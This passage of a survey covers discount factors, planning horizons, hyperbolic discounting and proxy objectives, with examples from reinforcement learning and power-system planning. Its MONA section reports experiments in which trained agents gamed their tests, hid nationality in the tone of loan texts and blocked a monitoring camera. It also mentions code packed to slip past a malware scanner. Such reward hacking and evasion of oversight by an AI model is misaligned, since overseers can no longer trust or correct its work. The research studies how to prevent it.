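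### Avoiding the choice of γ

A designer can avoid using a discount factor by maximising long-run average reward. In Schneckenreither's example, an agent that compares averages chooses the mail round without anyone having to find the threshold. Such methods typically subtract the average from every reward and add up the differences, which keeps the sums finite. Anton Schwartz published the first reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind in 1993, and later versions have convergence proofs.

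Naik and colleagues go further and argue that discounted learning, as usually defined, is not an optimisation problem. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy always exists if the program can store a separate choice for each state. Large systems can't do that, so they use function approximation, where a limited set of parameters covers all the states and changing the choice in one state changes it in others.

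Suppose a program can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". Going left is worth 10 from state A and 2 from state B, and going right is worth 5 from A and 6 from B. Neither policy is better from both states, so under the usual definition neither is optimal. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much each state matters. Left scores higher, 12 to 11, if A and B count equally, but right scores higher, 17 to 14, if B counts twice as much as A.

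One option is to weight states by how often the agent starts in them. Naik and colleagues reject this for endless tasks, because the agent may never return to its starting state. Another is to weight states by how often the policy visits them, which ranks policies the same way as average reward does, whatever the value of γ. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that run indefinitely, such as the cooling of a data centre. If a task has a natural starting point, as the timber owner's does, weighting by the starting state gives a valid optimisation problem, and γ still affects the answer.

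Average reward has a cost of its own, which is that it ignores everything temporary. When γ is close to 1, the value of a policy is roughly

$$V_\gamma \approx \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + b$$

where g is the average reward per step and b, the bias, measures how much the policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run pattern. A policy that loses 1,000 points at the start and then earns 2 per step has the same average as one that earns 2 per step from the beginning. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a family of stricter criteria that use b, and then further terms, to break such ties. An owner who faces a real interest rate would also want early losses to count, and for that owner average reward is simply the wrong objective.

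The logarithmic mapping of van Seijen and colleagues addresses a different problem. Function approximation often fails when γ is low. They tested programs on a row of 50 states in which moving left is the best action at every γ. A program with a separate value for each state learned to move left at every γ they tried. When neighbouring states shared parameters, performance collapsed below a certain γ, and this threshold was higher when more states shared a parameter.

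Van Seijen and colleagues argue that a low γ hurts learning because the difference in value between the best action and the next best varies too much from state to state. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the advantage of going left is multiplied by γ with each step away from the reward. At γ = 0.5, the advantage 50 steps out is about two quadrillionths of the advantage right next to the reward. A program with shared parameters fits the large differences and misses the tiny ones. A common explanation is that the differences are simply too small to learn, but multiplying all the rewards by 100, and therefore the differences too, did not noticeably help.

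Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. The value of a reward n steps away, γ^n, becomes n ln γ, so every step changes it by the same amount and the differences even out. This makes the algorithm more complicated. An even gamble between 1 and 0.01 is worth 0.505, but a program that averages the logarithms gets 0.1, so the method needs a second averaging step on the ordinary scale. The designer also has to set the smallest value that the program can distinguish from zero. The mapping makes a low factor easier to learn with but doesn't change the best plan under that factor, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would still choose the small reward in Denis's example.

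### Short horizons chosen for safety

A long horizon can also be dangerous, because it lets a program gain by setting up a situation in which bad behaviour scores well. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, discusses agents that optimise only for the current step. If such an agent had to imitate a person, it would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later, for example by giving the person a simple plan so that their next actions are easy to copy.

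An agent like that would be of little use for long tasks unless the foresight came from somewhere else. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting it from an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

1. The designer divides the task into steps small enough for an overseer, which can be a person or another model, to judge.
2. The agent takes one step.
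3. The overseer scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually comes of it.
4. The training algorithm adds this approval to any immediate reward for the step and adjusts the agent on that sum alone, as if γ were 0.
5. The agent takes the next step, and the overseer scores it in the same way.

In state s, the agent thus learns to choose the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r(s,a) + A(s,a) \right]$$

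where r is the immediate reward and A the approval. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, because the overseer approves of the early steps. If A exactly equalled the value of everything that follows under the best policy, the agent would learn the best policy. If A is the value of what would follow if an expert took over, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in an unwanted way through several steps that would not have earned it separately. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced the training of earlier steps.

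In one setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It scored high on those tests, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones.

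In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was English. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this model's accuracy. The change didn't affect the accuracy of the MONA model, which was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

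In the last setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both in, but a MONA agent did not. The researchers also tried intermediate horizons and added noise to the approval. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but made obstructing the camera more likely. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the agent obstructing the camera.

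MONA limits performance, because an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would hardly have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems capable enough that people might miss their reward hacking. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually still notice and correct reward hacking in those. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that fits into one step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers to the tests.

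### Depending on the overseer's foresight

An agent trained with MONA takes later consequences into account only as far as its overseer foresees them, so the overseer's ignorance, rather than the discount factor, can make it neglect the future. If the overseer of the timber program does not realise that felling the trees will flood the village, the program will learn to fell them, even if the floods would lower its later rewards.

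Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than making one, so an overseer can approve of good steps it would not have thought of itself. The overseers in their experiments also had far from perfect foresight. In the programming task, the overseer ignored how well the tests covered the problem, but the model still wrote better code than it did with ordinary training. The overseer does not have to recognise a trick to prevent it, either. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to make money by emailing malicious software, which a scanner catches. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees some use in it.

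This reply is more convincing about tricks than about honest oversights. An overseer who doesn't see the use of a trick won't approve it, which is what the designer wants, but an overseer who doesn't foresee a flood will also approve the step that causes it. Letting the overseer watch what happens before scoring could correct this, but it can bring the tricks back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the application's tone, because the copy responded to that tone. As approval depends more on real outcomes, MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning, gaining its foresight but also its tendency to learn tricks.

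In practice, the approval would often have to come from a trained model, which makes mistakes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this on the small grid. In the data released by the original researchers, an ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while an agent with perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other the trick, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best resulting agent also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

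An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of tricks is weak evidence that the learned approval was safe. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most of the settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera.

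## Cut-off horizons and discount rates that change with delay

A planner with a cut-off horizon has no reason to save anything for after the cut-off, as with the timber program and its three-year budget window. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water, and the owner can sell the electricity from each unit for 40 this fortnight or 90 next fortnight. A planner that counts only this fortnight's income releases all the water now and earns 4,000. Waiting would have earned 9,000, so the cut-off costs the owner 5,000. Even a planner that discounted future income steeply would have waited, as long as its discount factor was above about 0.44 a fortnight.

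Engineers call this the end-of-horizon effect. It also occurs in models of whole power systems. In *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025), the planner would empty the long-term storage by the last period if the model had no rule against it.

### Valuing what is left

The most direct fix is a terminal value. For reservoirs this is usually a water value, which *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) defines as the estimated net revenue that one more unit of stored water can bring in the future. The planner in the example can get 40 now, so it keeps the water whenever the water value is above 40. The estimate can therefore be quite rough.

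The planner makes the full error again if its estimate falls on the wrong side of 40. If it expects heavy rain to push next fortnight's price down to 35, it sets the water value at 35, releases everything and forgoes the same 5,000 as before. It also loses money if it sets the water value too high. If it holds the water because it expects a price of 90, and the price turns out to be 20, it loses 2,000.

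A cruder repair is to require the reservoir to end at a set level. In the example, requiring it to end the fortnight full saves the water. But if the two prices were swapped, the same rule would stop the planner from selling at 90 and cost the owner 5,000. The similar rule in *On long-duration storage*, which imposes a high penalty for missing the target level, can also bias decisions.

### Longer horizons and replanning

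A planner that looks two fortnights ahead keeps the water and plans to sell it at 90 in the second fortnight. The longer horizon only moves the cut-off, so if the price in the third fortnight is 120, this plan still empties the reservoir one fortnight too early. If the planner instead carries out only the first fortnight of its plan, then moves its window forward and replans, it sees prices of 90 and 120 at the start of the second fortnight and waits.

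This method is called a rolling horizon. Most US wholesale electricity markets use it for real-time decisions, with a short look-ahead, according to *On the Impact of Alternative Settlement Rules for State-of-Charge-Limited Resources* (2026). If the forecast shows a higher price soon, the market operator may instruct a battery to charge at a price that looks too high. The battery's owner then loses money if the higher price never comes.

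Replanning also fails if the window is too short. A planner with a one-fortnight window has no water left by the time it replans. A planner with a two-fortnight window fails if the prices run 40, 30, 90, because it considers only the first two prices and sells at 40.

*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a planning window is long enough. The operator solves the problem twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end of the window and once with it as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount in store after the first decision period, no later price can change the first decision. With prices of 40 then 90, both solutions keep all 100 units through the first fortnight, so two fortnights are enough. With prices of 40 then 30, one solution sells everything at once and the other keeps everything, so the operator needs to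 look further ahead.

Sometimes no window is long enough to stop the required final state from affecting today's best decision. Suppose a partly charged battery loses 20% of the energy that passes through it, and every later price stays between 80% and 100% of today's. If the battery may end empty, selling now is best. If it must end full, keeping the energy is best, because buying it back would cost more than the sale brings in. The two solutions therefore disagree about whether to sell now, however long the window is.

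Prat and colleagues measured the cost of short windows with Danish electricity prices from late 2024. They simulated four energy stores over three months, replanning every day. The fast stores hold 10 kilowatt-hours and fill in about half a day, while the slow ones hold 50 and take more than two days. They gave the planner every price inside its window, so the losses come from the windows and not from bad forecasts. The table gives profits in euros.

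| Store | One day, must end at its starting level | Two-day window | Five-day window | Window that passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35.11 | 40.82 | 40.85 | 40.85 |
| Fast, inefficient | 10.58 | 16.99 | 18.01 | 18.04 |
| Slow | 37.80 | 53.36 | 59.08 | 59.23 |
| Slow, leaks 1% an hour | −10.86 | 20.79 | 40.69 | 40.76 |

The two-day window, a common choice, cost the leaking store 49% of its profit but the efficient fast store only 0.1%. Fixing the end level made the leaking store lose money, because it had to keep paying to replace what leaked to return to half full. On actual prices, a five-day window, roughly the time the slow stores need to fill and empty once, was nearly as good as the full window in every case. But the test requires a guarantee against every possible future price, and the shortest window that passed it was sometimes as long as 410 hours, or 17 days.

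With imperfect forecasts, a longer window can even reduce profit. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (De-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulated batteries that trade on forecasts whose errors grow further into the future. In the price series closest to the real Estonian day-ahead market, the best window for a battery that takes eight hours to charge was 28 hours with almost perfect forecasts, 10 hours with realistic errors and 5 hours with errors ten times as large. Each series covered only two weeks, and some of the longest windows were barely more profitable than much shorter ones, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact hours.

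A good terminal value can replace forecasts where they become unreliable. In *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026), a planner that relied on a single weather forecast gained nothing from looking more than eight days ahead. Beyond that point, the value assigned to the final storage levels was a better guide than the forecasts. A planner that considered many possible forecasts still benefited from longer windows, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

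### A water value that was too low

Brazil got 58% of its electricity from hydropower in 2025. A central planning model uses forecasts of the water flowing into the reservoirs to calculate water values, which determine how much water the reservoirs release and the spot price of electricity. These forecasts tend to return to the average of a record that starts in 1931, so they have been too high during recent long droughts.

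In *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*, Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia (2026) prove for a simplified system that optimistic forecasts either lower the water value or leave it unchanged. At any reservoir level, the planner then releases at least as much water as it would with accurate forecasts. The effect is small in wet periods, when an extra unit of water is worth little, and largest in droughts.

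They then used Brazilian data to calculate two sets of water values, one from the official forecasts and one from corrected forecasts, and tested both on the same 2,000 simulated five-year periods. The average cost was 208 billion reais with the official forecasts, about seven times the 29 billion with the corrected ones. Power cuts occurred in 10.3% of the simulations with the official forecasts and 0.9% with the corrected ones. The planner using the official forecasts put off running fuel-burning plants in the early dry season, then had to run the most expensive ones when the reservoirs were low.

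The sevenfold difference includes a heavy penalty for power cuts and assumes that the corrected forecasts describe the rivers accurately and that nobody overrides the model. In practice, the operator does override it. During the 2021 drought, it ordered extra generation from fuel-burning plants, which cost consumers more than $3.8 billion. The historical records are consistent with biased forecasts, since plans made six months ahead sometimes overestimated the stored energy by about a third of the reservoirs' total capacity. But Brigatto and colleagues note that the records cannot prove the forecasts were to blame, because Brazil has never run its system on unbiased ones. Wet years can also hide the problem, as in 2022 and 2023, when the reservoirs refilled and the plans looked accurate again.

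### Putting things off forever

A window that moves with the planner can cause a stranger failure. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple example. An agent can collect a reward once, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and ignores all later ones.

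At the first step, the agent prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second, it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a fixed end date collects the reward at the last step that counts. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because after that the reward grows too slowly to make up for the delay.

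Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they discount the same way as the agent that never collects. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing like this.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The agent keeps changing its mind because the weight of a reward depends on how far away it is, and the distance shrinks as time passes. The best-known discounting rule with this problem is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away the weight

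$$\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

A higher k means more impatience, so the future gets less weight. Psychologists have found that this curve describes people's choices better than a constant discount rate does, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models.

Suppose k is 0.5 a day, and a person can have 50 today or 100 in five days. The 100 is worth 100/3.5 = 28.6 to them now, so they take the 50. If both rewards are 20 days further away, the 50 is worth 50/11 = 4.5 and the 100 is worth 100/13.5 = 7.4, so they plan to wait for the 100. They keep to that plan until the 50 is three days away, when the two are worth the same. After that they prefer the 50 and take it when it arrives.

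The order reverses because the implied discount rate falls with delay. The weight drops by 33% over the first day but by only 4% between day 20 and day 21. The five extra days therefore hardly matter when both rewards are far off, but they matter a great deal when the 50 is available now.

With exponential discounting, which uses a constant factor γ, each unit of the 100 always has γ⁵ times the weight of a unit of the 50, however far away both are. A person with a daily factor above 0.87 always prefers the 100, and one with a lower factor always prefers the 50. This consistency is convenient, but it doesn't make the exponential rule a law of rationality. As *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) recounts, Samuelson himself stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

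Lamont and colleagues produced a reversal in a simulated agent that had to choose between 4 now and 1,000 later. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and start working towards the 1,000 at the next step. It did this for all 200 steps and so never got the 1,000. With exponential discounting, it always kept to its plan. The run illustrates a reversal but doesn't show at what k reversals begin, because a higher k made the agent more patient in these experiments, whereas the formula implies it should make the agent less patient.

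How people respond to their own preference reversals depends on whether they foresee them. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) contrasts naive planners, who solve the problem afresh at every moment, with sophisticated ones, who look for a plan that their later selves will keep. Twenty days ahead, a sophisticated person in the example would give up as much as 38 of the 100 to rule out taking the 50.

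### When plans stay consistent

Lattimore and Hutter give the general condition for plans that never reverse because of discounting. Let d(t, s) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when

$$d(t,s) = \alpha_s\, d(t,1) \quad \text{for all } t \ge s$$

where α_s is a positive number that may depend on s but not on t. The agent may rescale all its remaining weights as time passes, but it has to keep their proportions. It could, for example, count 2030 half as much as 2029 and 2031 the same as 2030, provided that it sticks to those proportions when 2029 arrives.

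A fixed end date meets this condition because the same dates count whenever the agent makes the decision, but a moving window doesn't because new dates keep entering it. If the weights depend only on delay, they meet the condition only when they fall by the same proportion at every step, so exponential discounting is the only consistent rule. A public discount rate that declines with delay can therefore lead officials to reverse earlier decisions if they restart the schedule at every review.

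Consistency still allows γ to differ between situations. Pitis starts from a similar requirement, that a plan which looks better before an action should still look better after it, and derives a discount factor that can vary with the state and the action.

Even the hyperbolic curve can be consistent if it comes from uncertainty about a risk. Suppose a reward may be lost at a constant but unknown daily rate. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives for t days is exactly 1/(1+kt). But someone who reasons this way should also update k as time passes. If the reward has survived for 20 days, the risk is probably low, and their k should fall from 0.5 to 0.5/11, or about 0.045. The 100 in five days is then worth 81, so they wait for it as planned. They reverse their choice only if they keep using 0.5.

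### Helping someone who discounts hyperbolically

A program meant to help people reach distant goals has to predict what they will do without help, which depends on how they discount future rewards. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy. The person can reach a distant goal worth 1 or settle for a nearer distraction, such as watching television, that is worth less. At each step, the app can send a reminder that makes the person more patient for that step. The app gains a point if the person reaches the goal, loses a point if they choose the distraction, and receives a small penalty for each reminder.

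The app can miss a reminder the person needed or send one they did not need. Moore and colleagues treat the first mistake as worse, because the person then fails to reach the goal, while a needless reminder is only annoying.

Planning with a hyperbolic model of the person is difficult, because the standard equations of reinforcement learning assume a constant discount factor. Programs usually approximate the hyperbolic model by solving many exponential problems and averaging the results, which takes a lot of computation. Moore and colleagues asked whether a single, well-chosen γ could do the job, and compared two candidates:

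$$\gamma_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1+k}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{mhr}} = e^{-k}$$

The first, their own proposal, takes the steepest drop in the person's hyperbolic curve, which comes at the first step, and repeats it at every step. The second is an established method based on the mean hazard rate, the average of the uncertain risks described above. Both make the person look at least as impatient as they are, and the second always makes them look more impatient than the first does.

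Suppose k is 0.5, the distraction is available now and the goal is five steps away. The goal is then worth 0.29 to the person, 0.13 in the model with γ_safe and 0.08 in the model with γ_mhr.

| Value of the distraction | What the person would choose unaided | Prediction with γ_safe | Prediction with γ_mhr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Goal | Goal | Distraction |
| 0.20 | Goal | Distraction | Distraction |
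| 0.30 | Distraction | Distraction | Distraction |

With either model, the app sends a reminder in the last case, where the person needs one. Both also make it send a needless reminder in the middle case, and γ_mhr leads to another in the first. Moore and colleagues prove that, in general, neither factor makes the app miss a necessary reminder, and γ_safe leads to fewer needless ones. The proof assumes that the app has the correct k and an accurate model of the environment, that the result of each action is certain, that effort along the way costs nothing, and that the person always takes the option they value most. The app must also assume that a reminder makes the person perfectly patient, or it might not send a needed reminder because it predicts that the reminder would not work.

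The experiments relaxed several of these assumptions. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, lost utility when they made an effort, and sometimes chose at random. The app was given each person's k but had to learn where their actions led. Over 1,000 random problems with five runs each, the app did better with either exponential model than with the hyperbolic one, even though the hyperbolic one was correct.

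The hyperbolic model predicted more accurately how much people valued their options, but it led to more missed reminders. When the researchers gave it the true map of the environment, it performed as well as an app that had complete information. The extra missed reminders therefore came from errors in the learned map, which sometimes made the app wrongly predict that a person would reach the goal. The exponential models tend to send reminders, so the same errors less often led to a missed one. Drawing more samples to improve the hyperbolic approximation didn't help, and the hyperbolic model already took far more computing time.

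Erring on the side of sending reminders helps only up to a point. An app that sent one at every step missed none but did badly overall, because so many were needless. With a discount factor 0.2 higher than γ_safe, the app missed more reminders and scored lower. An app that learned γ from the person's behaviour also did worse than one that used γ_safe, especially early on, though the gap narrowed when the goal was further away.

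The comparison does not isolate the effect of the discounting model. The apps with fixed exponential factors treated reminders as fully effective, while the app with the hyperbolic model used the reminders' true, weaker effect. That difference may explain some of the extra reminders. The scoring also favoured sending reminders, since the penalty was 1 point for reaching the distraction but only 0.1 or 0.2 for a reminder (the paper gives both figures). If needless reminders made people delete the app, the more accurate model might do better.

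All the people in these experiments were simulated, and each problem had only 8 to 20 states. With real users, the app would have to estimate k, for example from a questionnaire, and the experiments did not test the effect of errors in that estimate. The simulated people also never reversed their plans, because Moore and colleagues left replanning out of the model. So the results don't cover someone who sincerely plans to do therapy next week and skips it when the day comes, or an app that helps that person commit in advance.

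## Proxy goals that leave out later effects

A procedure with a long horizon and a high discount factor can still neglect the future if its objective measures the wrong thing. When the real goal is slow or hard to measure, designers often use a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for it. The risk is greatest when the proxy leaves out a resource that brings later benefits, such as customers' trust, a worker's health or the condition of a machine, because the procedure can then raise its score by wearing that resource down.

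An online service might have ten hours of work a week to divide between new content and upkeep. An hour spent on content earns one unit of income when readers fully trust the service, and proportionally less as trust falls. Three hours of upkeep a week, such as correcting errors and answering complaints, keep trust steady. Without upkeep, trust falls by 10% a week. The owner wants to maximise income over the years, but has a program maximise the hours spent on content because they are easy to count.

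The proxy works well at first. Suppose the staff spend five hours on content and three on upkeep, with two hours idle. The program moves the idle hours to content, which raises both its score and the weekly earnings from 5 to 7. Any further hours have to come out of upkeep. The program moves those three hours to content as well, and its score rises to 10. Earnings also rise to 10 in the first week, but then fall.

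| Week | Earnings without upkeep | Total so far | Earnings with upkeep | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 34.39 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 40.95 | 7 | 35 |
| 8 | 4.78 | 56.95 | 7 | 56 |
| 9 | 4.30 | 61.26 | 7 | 63 |
| 52 | 0.05 | 99.58 | 7 | 364 |

In a one-week test, dropping upkeep earns 43% more than keeping it. Its weekly earnings fall behind in week 5 and its total earnings in week 9, so a test that compares totals has to run for nine weeks to give the right answer. By then, trust is down to 39% of its original level. If upkeep can only hold trust there and not restore it, the service will earn 2.7 a week from then on instead of 7.

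A program with the right goal but a low discount factor chooses the same plan. If it maximises discounted earnings, the two plans are worth

$$\frac{10}{1-0.9\gamma} \;\text{ without upkeep} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7}{1-\gamma} \;\text{ with upkeep.}$$

The program therefore drops upkeep whenever γ is below 3/3.7, or about 0.811 a week, an effective horizon of a little over five weeks. If trust fell more slowly, the threshold would be higher. Lower trust reduces the earnings from both plans in the same proportion, so the program never resumes upkeep.

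Someone who sees only that the program skips upkeep can't tell whether the discount factor or the goal is wrong. Raising γ to 0.95 would show which. A program that maximises earnings would start doing upkeep, but one that maximises hours of content would still skip it, because 10 hours a week is more than 7 at any discount factor.

### How much an incomplete objective can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions the loss from such an omission has no limit. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until its score is as high as possible.

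If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could increase its score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a counted one, so it could not already have reached the highest score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective.

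Suppose that system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As it increases revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, utility first climbs to 20, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculations, optimising any of the six pairs of attributes for long enough left utility below where it started.

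The loss is moderate here because no attribute can fall below zero. Without that floor, the loss can be far larger. Suppose a company can trade one unit of trust for one unit of revenue as often as it likes. The first unit of revenue is worth 8, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. Losing the first unit of trust reduces total value by 1, and each further unit lost reduces it by twice as much as the one before.

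| Units traded | Gain from revenue | Loss from trust | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 15.75 | 63 | −47.25 |
| 10 | 15.98 | 1,023 | −1,007 |

A program that maximises revenue keeps trading, because every trade adds a little revenue. The total gain cannot exceed 16, while the loss grows without limit.

The general theorem uses a utility function U(s), which gives the person's utility in state s, and a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, which says which states are possible. It requires the set

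$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

to be compact for every level of utility u. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Whatever level u one picks, optimising any incomplete objective then eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of counted attributes and every optimisation method. The compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails, there is at least one incomplete objective that a robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

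Real cases often break these conditions. Trust can fall only so far, because a service that nobody trusts earns nothing and has nothing more to lose. Training usually stops long before a program reaches the highest possible score, and designers revise objectives that work badly. Attributes in the model compete for resources, but in practice one may support another. An objective that counts earnings over many years protects trust without mentioning it, because trust produces the later earnings. A short horizon fits the model better, because if each week's earnings are a separate attribute, a one-week test omits all but the first.

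Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more modest result that applies even where losses are limited. In their model, an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated, puts too little effort into the rest and so produces less total value than it could. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift effort towards the tasks that an employer can measure.

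This loss can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split of ten hours is five for each. If the evaluation covers only one quality, and the agent follows the evaluation and the real goal in equal measure, it spends eight hours on that quality and two on the other. Total value falls by only about 5%. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair may need its own check. Developers' spending on checks usually grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

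### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can prevent the loss. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase in the score is then a real gain, as long as the objective gives the counted attributes the same value the person would. In the online service, the program could use the idle hours but could not let trust fall. However, a robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

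The other change is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in its score before the first review. The safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only if doing so frees resources for one that the objective counts.

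At each review, the person includes the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. Any increase in the score near the current state is then a real gain. In the trading example, revenue is the right target for the first two trades. The third would gain 2 and lose 4, so the person should stop the program or tell it to rebuild trust. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. The robot leaves omitted attributes unchanged, and each new objective includes the attributes that bring the most and the least utility per unit of resource.

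These guarantees hold only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the time between reviews and does not obstruct the person who revises its objective. That person must also see the state of every attribute. If the owner of the online service looks only at weekly earnings, the plan without upkeep seems better for the first four weeks. An owner who restores upkeep after seeing the drop in week 5 is left with trust at 59% and earnings of 4.1 a week. To catch the problem earlier, the owner would have to measure trust itself, which designers often leave out because it is hard to measure.

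### When a proxy stays safe

Proxies tend to fail when they are optimised hard. This is called Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The usual statement is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This is too strong if taken literally, because some proxies remain useful however hard one optimises them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when this happens. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error. They represent optimisation as keeping only the cases whose proxy score is above a cut-off m, and calculate how G changes as m rises. The online service would be optimising in this way if it tried hundreds of formats and kept those with the highest earnings in the first week. G would be the part of a format's earnings that lasts,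 and ξ the part that comes from using up trust.

If G and ξ both follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ, a higher cut-off keeps raising the goal. For high cut-offs,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, about 80% of a very high score reflects the real goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the proxy becomes almost useless for ranking the top scorers against one another.

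The result can be very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with personal wealth. In the service, a few formats might bring in huge one-off sums through misleading offers. The highest scores would then come almost entirely from the error. In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, so raising the cut-off drives the goal towards zero. With one choice of parameters, doubling an already high cut-off reduces the expected value of the goal to a quarter of what it was. They call this fall towards zero the strong form of the law. In the weak form, the goal merely stays below its maximum.

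The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar course in language model training, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early on but stops doing so when training reaches unfamiliar kinds of output. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model that was rewarded in training for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Because the model did not get worse by the true measure, this looks more like the weak form than the strong one.

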